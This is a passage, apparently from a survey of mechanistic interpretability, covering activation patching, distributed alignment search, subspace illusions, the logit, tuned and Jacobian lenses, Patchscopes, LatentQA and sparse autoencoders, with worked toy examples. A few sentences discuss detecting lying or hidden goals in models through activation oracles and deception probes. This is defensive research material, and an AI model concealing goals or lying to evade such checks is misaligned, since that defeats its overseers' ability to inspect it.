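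| Geiger and colleagues | Hidden states of single tokens | Any other example | Agreement with the algorithm's predicted output |
| Meng and colleagues | Hidden states and module outputs | The same prompt with noise | Recovery of the answer, then successful edits |
| Wang and colleagues | A head's output along chosen paths | The same template with unrelated names | A faithful, complete and minimal circuit |

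The two mediation studies start with a property that linguists or social scientists care about and measure where in the network it affects the output. Because they don't try to describe the whole computation, they can average over many sentences and compare models. Work on causal abstraction starts with an algorithm, often from linguistics or logic, and tests whether the network follows it. Wang and colleagues started with the network's components and worked towards an algorithm, adjusting their account as they found new attention heads.

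If the proposed algorithm is mistaken, its predictions can fail in an interchange experiment. A circuit, by contrast, can reproduce the behaviour even when the researcher's description of its heads is mistaken, because faithfulness tests only the choice of components. But a successful interchange at one location may not show how the model computed the value there or how it uses that value, which circuit analysis examines in detail. The best evidence for a mechanism would come from using both approaches.

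### Finding a direction to swap

A single neuron is often the wrong thing to swap. In the earlier polysemantic example, a plural subject adds (1, 1) to two neurons and past tense adds (1, −1). A plural subject in the present tense therefore gives (1, 1), and a singular subject in the past tense gives (1, −1). Changing only the number in the present-tense input should give (0, 0). Copying the first neuron's activation from the past-tense input changes nothing, and copying the second neuron's gives (1, −1), which changes the tense as well as the number.

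The solution is to swap along a direction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of these methods, calls this a distributed interchange intervention. If $h_b$ is the hidden state to be changed and $h_s$ the one that supplies the new value,

$$h' = h_b + R^{\mathsf T}R\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. In the example, $R = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_s - h_b = (0, -2)$. Multiplying by $R$ gives $-\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying that by $R^{\mathsf T}$ gives (−1, −1). The new state is therefore $(1, 1) + (-1, -1) = (0, 0)$, as required.

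Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to learn $R$. The researcher freezes the model, chooses a location and a number of directions, and trains $R$ by gradient descent so that each swap produces the output the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of swaps on new pairs that produce the predicted output.

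Like a probe, DAS is supervised, but it is trained to change the model's behaviour rather than to predict a label, so it can't succeed by finding information that has no effect on the output. However, searching over all possible directions for the one with the right effect creates a different risk.

### Misleading subspaces

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that swapping along a direction can produce the predicted behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. A network with three hidden values is enough to see how. Let $x$ be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and suppose the network computes

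$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad d = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

where $d$ is the preference for "are". The network uses only the third value in practice. The first follows the subject's number, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. The table gives the result of copying values from a singular run into a plural run.

| What is swapped | Patched state | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
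| First value | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last swap reverses the preference perfectly without changing the value the network uses. Because the inputs differ in the first value, the swap moves the state along the direction. This also changes the second value to −1, which changes the output. A researcher who trusted the score would conclude that the network represents number along (1, 1, 0).

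Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They connected these cases to ROME, which would help explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little. Their check is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not. In the example, removing the part with no effect leaves only the second value, and swapping that value changes nothing.

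In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, including several developers of DAS, showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the check can reject explanations that both sides would accept. They also argued that the illusions found in real models came from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. This is a reasonable objection to using the check as a general rule, but it doesn't remove the problem in the example, where the swap creates a value that the network never computes. Researchers should at least test whether the patched values stay within their normal range and whether the direction still works on different kinds of sentence.

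### Mapping any network to any algorithm

DAS looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping between hidden states and the algorithm's variables can be any function.

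The argument resembles an earlier proof by Pimentel, who also coauthored this paper, that hidden states contain all the information in the input. A sufficiently powerful mapping can therefore compute any variable the algorithm uses. After the swap, it can produce a hidden state from which the network gives the predicted output, so the network can pass the test because of what the mapping computes.

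In one experiment, non-linear mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task at all. A high score is therefore not sufficient evidence by itself that a model uses a variable. The definition gives no principled way to choose between a linear mapping, which may miss variables that a model uses, and an unrestricted one, which can find variables in any model. The dispute over probe complexity involves the same difficulty.

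The 2020 and 2021 experiments swapped whole hidden states and learned no mapping, so the result doesn't undermine them in the same way. But it means later studies need to justify the kind of mapping they allow, and a random network is a useful baseline for this.

### Benchmarks for both communities

By 2024 there were many methods for finding components or directions, often tested on different models and tasks. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) addressed this with *CausalGym*, which turns a collection of psycholinguistic tests, including tests of agreement, into minimal pairs for interventions. Each method finds a direction and is scored on how strongly swapping activations along it changes the model's choice of continuation. Linear probes can therefore be compared with DAS on their causal effects rather than on how accurately they predict labels.

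They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and DAS had the largest effects. This is partly expected, since DAS trains on the effect that the benchmark measures. They then used DAS to track how the one-billion-parameter model learned two difficult phenomena during training: when words like "any" are allowed, and how a question word is linked to the gap it fills, as in "what she ate". The model learned the mechanisms for both in distinct stages rather than gradually.

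The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), has two tracks and covers five models and four tasks, including the indirect-object task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes the tracks as two widely studied directions that previously lacked a way to compare methods.

The first track is about finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark measures the performance of circuits of different sizes. For a circuit $C$, the score is

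$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything swapped out. This is the normalised recovery again, now for a whole circuit. MIB uses it in two ways. One measure rewards high values of $f$, and the other rewards values close to 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower the logit of the correct name might do well on the first and badly on the second, because it performs the task better than the model does. Earlier papers had often used the single word "faithfulness" for both aims.

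The best methods in this track were attribution and mask optimisation. Attribution patching avoids running a separate swap for every component by estimating all the effects from gradients:

$$\Delta d \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the component's value in the corrupted run. Mask optimisation instead learns which connections to keep, much as Voita and colleagues learned gates for attention heads.

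The second track is about finding a variable of a proposed algorithm in a hidden state. DAS performed best here too. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, which is disappointing because they are meant to be more meaningful units. Comparing these features with neurons is fairer than comparing them with DAS, because DAS is trained on the variable in question, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels.

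In the BlackboxNLP workshop's 2025 shared task, teams competed to improve on the earlier MIB results. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and made notable gains by combining methods or by adding regularisation, which limits how closely a method fits its training examples. One team entered two methods in the other track and also improved on the earlier results.

These rankings are provisional because there are so few entries. The tasks are also narrow. Orgad and colleagues point out that many mechanistic studies examine the prediction of a single next token, while people use models to write long texts, so the findings may not apply to that use. In the second track, the gains came from low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the hidden states. Non-linear projections may capture variables that DAS misses. But given Sutter and colleagues' result, a higher score is convincing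 only if the same method fails on a network that can't do the task.

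## Translating hidden states into vocabulary words

Activation patching can show that a hidden state affects the choice between "are" and "is", but the researcher has to decide in advance which inputs to swap and which words to compare. The logit lens requires neither decision. It converts any hidden state into a ranked list of words, using the matrix that the model uses to produce its output.

### The logit lens

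Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the method to a 2020 post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. It relies on the additive form of the residual stream. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, the model's final logits are

$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big),$$

where $U$ is the output matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the final normalisation. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

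$$z^{(\ell)} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The result is what the model would predict after layer $\ell$ if the remaining layers added nothing.

In an invented example that ignores normalisation, each hidden state has two numbers. The first number is high when a verb should come next, and the second is positive for plural and negative for singular. The rows of $U$ are (−1, 0) for "door", (1, −1) for "is" and (1, 1) for "are". The model has read "The keys to the cabinet".

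| Layer | Hidden state at "cabinet" | Score of "door" | Score of "is" | Score of "are" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (−2, 0) | 2 | −2 | −2 | door |
| 20 | (2, −1) | −2 | 3 | 1 | is |
| 30 | (2, 2) | −2 | 0 | 4 | are |

The model seems to predict "cabinet door" first, then a verb that agrees with the nearest noun, and finally the correct verb. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

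The table doesn't show that the "is" at layer 20 plays any part in the computation. One way to test this is to swap in a layer-20 state that decodes to "are", taken from a similar sentence, and check whether the updates from later layers change as well as the output. Pushing the hidden state towards "are" and checking only the output is a weaker test, because the residual stream would carry the push straight to the output even if no later layer used it.

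### Feed-forward layers as memories

NLP researchers applied the same matrix to the model's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied the feed-forward modules, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Leaving out bias terms, they wrote the output of a module as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

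Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines which inputs activate it, and a value $v_i$, which the module adds to the hidden state in proportion to the activation $m_i$. In this view, the module looks up stored responses to patterns in the text.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined which text activates the feed-forward neurons of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers randomly chose ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. NLP graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's 25 sentence beginnings. They found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, and 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes".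 In higher layers they more often concerned meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes.

Three out of 25 is a low threshold, and only one student examined each neuron. The study also had no random baseline for the keys, and all the sentences came from one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues later showed that using a single dataset can create an illusion of meaning.

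Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector $v_i$ by the output matrix and took the top word. They compared it with the word that followed the sentence beginning that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons therefore store a pattern together with a likely next word, though most fail this strict test. A single neuron also rarely determines its layer's output. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top word differed from the top word of any of its neurons.

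Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes among the top 30 words of each value. If $e_w$ is the output vector of word $w$, a neuron multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by

$$\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

In the invented example, a neuron with value (0, 1) and activation 3 would turn the layer-20 state into the layer-30 state. It adds 3 to the score of "are" and subtracts 3 from the score of "is". This multiplies their unnormalised probabilities by $e^3$ and $e^{-3}$, so "are" becomes about 400 times more probable relative to "is".

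Graduate students again did the annotation, this time counting a theme if it covered at least four of the 30 words. As a baseline, they also annotated random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom".

| Share of top words that fit a theme | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
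| Real value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

Random vectors would therefore give about two-fifths of the apparent interpretability. The contrast is much stronger for themes of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the top words for GPT-2's real vectors and 4% for its random ones. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some themes, because the words came without context and some themes require specialist knowledge.

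They also found that feed-forward modules work mainly by promoting words. When a word stopped being the top prediction, the strongest neurons had given it an average score near zero, so it was displaced mostly because other words' scores rose above its own.

Finally, they used the readings to change GPT-2's behaviour. They spent less than five minutes choosing ten neurons whose top words included "safe" and "thank", then held their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though GPT-2 became somewhat less accurate at predicting text in general. Ten neurons that an automatic tool had rated as non-toxic lowered the share only to 52.7%, so choosing neurons by the themes of their top words worked better. This is causal evidence about what the neurons do when forced on. To show that GPT-2 relies on them in ordinary text,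 researchers would have to switch them off where they are normally active and check that the words they promote become less likely.

Geva and colleagues had also applied the output matrix to the residual stream in their first paper, which amounts to using the logit lens. Neither of their papers cites nostalgebraist's post, so they may well have arrived at the idea independently. The second does cite the 2021 work on transformer circuits by Elhage and colleagues. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues cited Geva's second paper as an application of the logit lens, and Saphra and Wiegreffe group the two as descendants of probing. NLP researchers still use the memory view, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

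### Why early layers need translation

Geva and colleagues called it naive to assume that every layer uses the same coordinates as the output. Belrose and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. In BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two openly available language models, the logit lens often returned the input word in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo, another open model, it consistently favoured some words over others. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from GPT-Neo's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

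They give two reasons. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, and the logit lens omits that vector. The meaning of each coordinate also drifts from layer to layer. Suppose an early layer in the invented example stores its two numbers in the opposite order. The state (3, −1), which represents a singular verb, then appears as (−1, 3). The logit lens gives "are" a score of 2 and "is" a score of −4, when the correct scores are 2 and 4.

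The tuned lens corrects both problems with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Here $A_\ell$ would swap the two numbers back. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, but not the model itself, to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested.

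This makes the tuned lens a probe, which raises the usual worry that the probe has learned things by itself. For GPT-2 XL, $A_\ell$ would have $1{,}600^2$, or about 2.6 million, weights at each layer. Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the lens to match the model's predictions rather than the correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. That is a good answer to half of the problem, but the lens can still report a word before the model has computed it. For example, it can learn that a feature at layer 10 usually leads to a certain word at layer 40, and report the word 30 layers early. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens.

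Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same information. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model's hidden states. Removing the directions that mattered most to the lens tended to have an unusually large effect on the model too. They also proposed a stricter criterion, under which a change to the hidden state should affect the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. For example, a change that doubles the probability the lens gives to "dog" should have a similar effect on the model's prediction.

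### Whether Llama 2 passes through English

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to test whether a language model trained mostly on English translates other languages into English, processes them, and translates the answer back, as many people assume. It tested three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

The researchers needed prompts with an obvious next word that belongs to only one language. One kind of prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The correct next word is the Chinese word for "flower". That word and its English equivalent are each a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the researchers could read the probabilities of both at every layer. They used 139 such Chinese words, and also tested German, French and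 Russian.

For translation and for filling in a missing word, the results followed the same course in all three models:

1. In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. The lens spread its predictions almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.
2. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply.
3. The Chinese word then overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers.

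When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent rose together. In the other languages, the English word's probability rose first even when the task was only repetition.

Wendler and colleagues rightly chose a less accurate tool over the tuned lens. The tuned lens would have been trained to map an English-like state in the middle layers to the Chinese word that the model eventually produces, which would have hidden the effect they were looking for.

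After examining the geometry of the hidden states, they proposed that the middle layers work with concepts that are partly independent of any language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. This is more cautious than the popular assumption that the model translates into English. The logit lens cannot easily distinguish the two because it has to express every state in vocabulary words. Even an abstract concept of a flower will come out as the nearest word.

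A paper in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 studied the question without translating hidden states into vocabulary words. The researchers modelled each language's region of the hidden states as a mixture of Gaussians and measured how the languages influence one another. They found only weak signs of a dominant language in the middle layers, affecting a fraction of tokens, and concluded that a combination of shared and language-specific spaces explains the models better than translation into one language.

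Both results are compatible with a shared space, and neither supports the idea that models literally translate into English. They differ on how strongly English shapes that space, but they measure different things. Wendler and colleagues compared hidden states with output words on prompts chosen to have one obvious answer, where a bias towards English would be easiest to see.

Neither result shows that the model uses the English word. To test this, researchers could remove from a middle layer the direction that separates "flower" from its Chinese equivalent, leaving what the two words share. If the model produced the Chinese word as reliably as it does after removing a random direction of the same size, the English reading would probably be a side effect.

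### The Jacobian lens

Both lenses read a hidden state as a prediction of the next word. At "keys", however, the next word is "to", while the plural number matters only for a verb that comes later. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how a hidden state affects the model's outputs at its own position and at later ones. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method starts from a matrix of average derivatives,

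$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t,$$

where $h_\ell^t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and the average covers many prompts and positions. Each entry estimates how much a small change in one number of the hidden state changes one number of a final hidden state. The reading is then

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

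If later layers never responded to the hidden state, $J_\ell$ would only rescale it, and the result would be the same as the logit lens. The tuned lens also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, but researchers train that matrix to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens calculates its matrix from the network's response to changes in the hidden state.

Gurnee and colleagues found the lens useful for tasks that require several steps of reasoning or planning ahead. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeated the output. The lens reads single tokens, so "photo" could stand for photography or for the first piece of "photoperiodism".

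The Jacobian lens comes closer to a causal measure than the other two because it is built from derivatives. But these derivatives are averaged over many prompts and describe small changes, and the model may respond differently on a particular prompt. Each row of $UJ_\ell$ gives a direction for one word, which researchers can add or remove like a steering vector. A reading is causal on a prompt if removing its direction changes the later steps that supposedly depend on it, while removing an unrelated word's direction doesn't.

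### Asking a model to describe hidden states

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the language model do the decoding. The researcher copies a hidden state into a different prompt, such as

"cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?",

where it replaces the hidden state at the question mark. The examples encourage the model to repeat whatever comes before each arrow, so its next word should name what the copied state represents. Other prompts can ask for more. Barez and colleagues give the example of copying the state for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about largest cities and checking whether the model answers "London".

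The operation is activation patching, but researchers use the second prompt only to read the state. The answer "London" doesn't show that the original state contained London, since the model could have worked it out from "United Kingdom" after the copy. The copied state may also be so unusual in its new context that the model gives a garbled description of it. To show that the original computation used the information, researchers have to change the relevant part of the state while the model processes the first prompt, and check whether the output changes as it should if the description is correct.

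LatentQA deals with unfamiliar hidden states by training a model to answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues built training examples from prompts with a known effect. One prompt is a request for a reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The training question is how the assistant writes its responses, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory. The model being trained sees only the hidden state and the question. If it is trained on too few kinds of example, it can memorise superficial links between states and answers, so later systems called activation oracles use more varied training data.

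A second problem, which more data doesn't remove, is that the describing model may reconstruct the original text from the hidden state and then answer as any reader of the text would. For example, an oracle could correctly say that a prompt asks for a lie without detecting anything about how the model decides to lie. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread in existing systems of this kind. This is unsurprising given Pimentel and colleagues' argument, since hidden states generally contain enough information to recover the input and a language model is a very powerful decoder.

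As with deception probes, researchers can expose this shortcut by comparing the oracle with a model that sees only the text. A stronger check uses a model trained to have a goal or piece of knowledge that its prompt doesn't reveal. Even then, a correct description shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. To show that the information affects the model's behaviour, researchers would have to alter the part of the hidden state that the description refers to, keep the text fixed, and find that the behaviour and the oracle's answer change together.

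## Decomposing hidden states into sparse features

In his survey of probing, Belinkov pointed out that researchers have to choose a property before training a probe to look for it. The wrong choice can hide how a model organises its information, as it did with the first linear probes for Othello. Researchers can instead split hidden states into parts without using labels, then work out what each part responds to.

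There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum of other vectors, so this approach needs an assumption about the parts. Researchers usually assume that a model can represent a very large number of features but that only a few are present in any one piece of text. Each hidden state should then be a sum of a few directions from a large shared set, called a dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that research on finding such dictionaries, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, goes back decades. NLP researchers were applying these methods to static word embeddings by 2015.

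### Sparse word vectors

The individual numbers in an ordinary word embedding rarely have a recognisable meaning. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted embeddings into longer vectors that consist mostly of zeros. They minimised

$$\sum_i \left( \|x_i - D a_i\|^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \right) + \tau \|D\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the original vector of word $i$, the columns of $D$ are the directions in the dictionary, and $a_i$ gives the amount of each direction in the word. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values in $a_i$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The third keeps the directions short, since otherwise $D$ could grow while $a_i$ shrank and the second term would have no effect. With GloVe, a standard set of embeddings, they turned 300 numbers per word into 3,000, of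 which 91% were zero.

They used a word intrusion test to find out whether the new dimensions were meaningful. They took the four words with the highest values on one dimension, added a word from the bottom half of the same dimension, and asked three judges to pick the odd one out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judges averaged 57% accuracy on the original embeddings and 71% on the sparse ones.

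In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) replaced sparse coding with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Their autoencoder turned each 300-number embedding into 1,000 values between 0 and 1, one per unit, then rebuilt the embedding from those values. One penalty applied to any unit whose average value over the vocabulary exceeded 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty by having a small value for every word, so they added a second penalty, $z(1-z)$ for each value $z$, which is zero only when $z$ is 0 or 1.

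They ran the intrusion test on all three kinds of vector, starting from GloVe and from another set of embeddings, word2vec.

| Starting embeddings | Original | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

SPINE did far better, but the older method's scores were surprisingly low compared with the 71% reported in its own paper. Faruqui and colleagues tested the dimensions whose values varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random. Subramanian and colleagues also gave the older method only 1,000 dimensions, while Faruqui and colleagues used 3,000 for GloVe. These differences probably explain part of why the older method scored lower than in its own paper, and they make interpretability scores from different papers hard to compare.

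Subramanian and colleagues also found that with 2,000 or more dimensions, each dimension was easier to interpret, but the vectors were much less useful for tasks such as classifying text. In the extreme case, where each word has its own dimension, anyone could interpret the dimensions, but the vectors would contain nothing about how words are related. High scores from human judges are therefore not enough to show that a decomposition is good.

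### Several meanings in one vector

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave a reason to expect that embeddings are sums. The word "tie" can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but a static embedding has only one vector for both. Under a simplified model of how text is produced, they proved that this vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors that the senses would have had as separate words. The weights are the senses' shares of the word's occurrences. If 60% of the ties in a corpus are clothing and 40% are matches,

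$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.6\, v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.4\, v_{\text{match}}.$$

They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words, replacing every occurrence of either word with the same made-up token. They then trained a vector for the token and compared it with the predicted average. With GloVe vectors, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for ten pairs, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. It was still 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary.

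Sparse coding can recover a word's senses from ordinary embeddings. Arora and colleagues wrote each word as a combination of at most five directions from a dictionary of about 2,000. For "tie", the words nearest one direction included "trousers" and "blouse", those nearest another included "goalless" and "equaliser", and those nearest a third included "wires" and "cables". A fourth direction was about opera singers, which they counted as a mistake. In a test of picking out a word's true senses from a list of 20 that also included senses of other words, the method did about as well as non-native English speakers.

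### Dictionary learning on BERT

A transformer's hidden states change with context, so a dictionary for them might contain grammatical patterns as well as word senses. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues shared Belinkov's concern that probes can only confirm structure researchers already have in mind. They learned a single dictionary for the hidden states from all layers of a 12-layer BERT. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, they expected directions from lower layers to persist in higher ones. The shared dictionary let them follow a direction from layer to layer.

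One direction concerned the word "left". At layer 0, the sentences that activated it most used the word in several senses, as in "left his family", "left wing" and "left hand". By layer 4, they all used it to mean leaving. In a corpus with part-of-speech labels, a classifier using only the direction's activation at layer 4 distinguished the verb "left" from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%. A BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%, but a tagger has to handle every word, while Yun and colleagues fitted their classifier to this one. It is more impressive that they learned the direction itself without labels.

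They also found a direction for strings of adjectives, and one for measurements followed by a conversion, as in "120 °F (49 °C)". At layer 4, the conversion direction responded to numbers in parentheses generally, and the full pattern appeared only at layer 8. This example shows what the method can add, since few researchers would have thought to train a probe for unit conversions. However, these descriptions rest largely on the texts that activate each direction most, which can be misleading, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in the same year. Yun and colleagues also did not test whether altering the directions changed BERT's predictions.

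### The sparse autoencoder

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain polysemantic neurons. Under this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction, which works because few features are active together. Arora and colleagues had already found several meanings added together in one vector. The superposition hypothesis extended this idea to neural networks in general and gave researchers a reason to look for dictionaries much larger than the hidden state.

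A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary. For a hidden state $x$, the encoder computes a list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

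$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

over many hidden states, while the language model stays fixed. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers but the model represents three features. A plural subject has the direction (1, 0), past tense has (0, 1), and quoted speech has (−0.6, −0.8). Both biases are zero, and the encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

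| Features present, with strengths | Hidden state $x$ | Activations $z$ | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Plural 2, past 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Quotation 3 | (−1.8, −2.4) | (0, 0, 3) | (−1.8, −2.4) | 0 |
| Plural 2, quotation 1 | (1.4, −0.8) | (1.4, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.64 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for the second row is $0 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. For the last row it is $0.64 + 0.1 \times 1.4 = 0.78$, because the directions for plural and quotation partly cancel and the encoder misses the quotation. If this combination is rare, the error hardly affects the average loss. Yun and colleagues' method would do better on this row, because it searches for the best activations for each hidden state separately. An SAE is somewhat less accurate but computes the activations in one quick step, which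 makes it practical to process billions of hidden states.

In 2023, two groups reported that SAEs found interpretable features in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to about 131,000 features and found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language, among others. In a blind rating, the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Forcing a feature to be active made the model write the corresponding kind of text.

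Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied the residual streams of small Pythia models. They had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. The predictions were more accurate for these features than for neurons or for directions found by standard statistical methods. They also used activation patching on the indirect-object task, and located the relevant information more precisely with these features than with earlier decompositions.

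The assumption of sparsity and the use of autoencoders were not new, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list sparse encoding among the longstanding interests of NLP interpretability. But these studies applied the method to the internal states of generative language models, linked it to a theory of why neurons are polysemantic, and tested what the features do. The dictionaries also soon grew much larger, and in 2024 Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Even this dictionary was incomplete. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude could list every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

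### When one feature absorbs another

The training objective can also produce features that don't match the model's own. Suppose the hidden state (1, 1) is the sum of a feature for the word "children", with direction (1, 0), and a feature for plural subjects, with direction (0, 1). Representing it with both features gives a sparsity penalty proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41 to rebuild the same state. If the dictionary has room, the SAE can lower its loss by learning the combined feature for "children" and leaving the plural feature inactive on that word.

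This problem is called feature absorption. A feature that appears to stand for plural subjects may have exceptions that nobody notices, because people usually judge a feature by the texts where it is active. Removing the feature would also leave intact the information that "children" is plural. In a related problem, feature splitting, a single concept splits into several narrower features. O'Neill and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features when only their random starting weights differ. This makes it hard to regard the features of any one SAE as the basic parts of the model.

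### Agreement circuits made of features

Researchers had used attention heads, each of which can have several functions, to build circuits such as the one for identifying indirect objects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used SAE features instead. One of its main examples was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb.

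An SAE never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly, and replacing the state with its reconstruction would change the model. Marks and colleagues therefore kept the error as a separate term:

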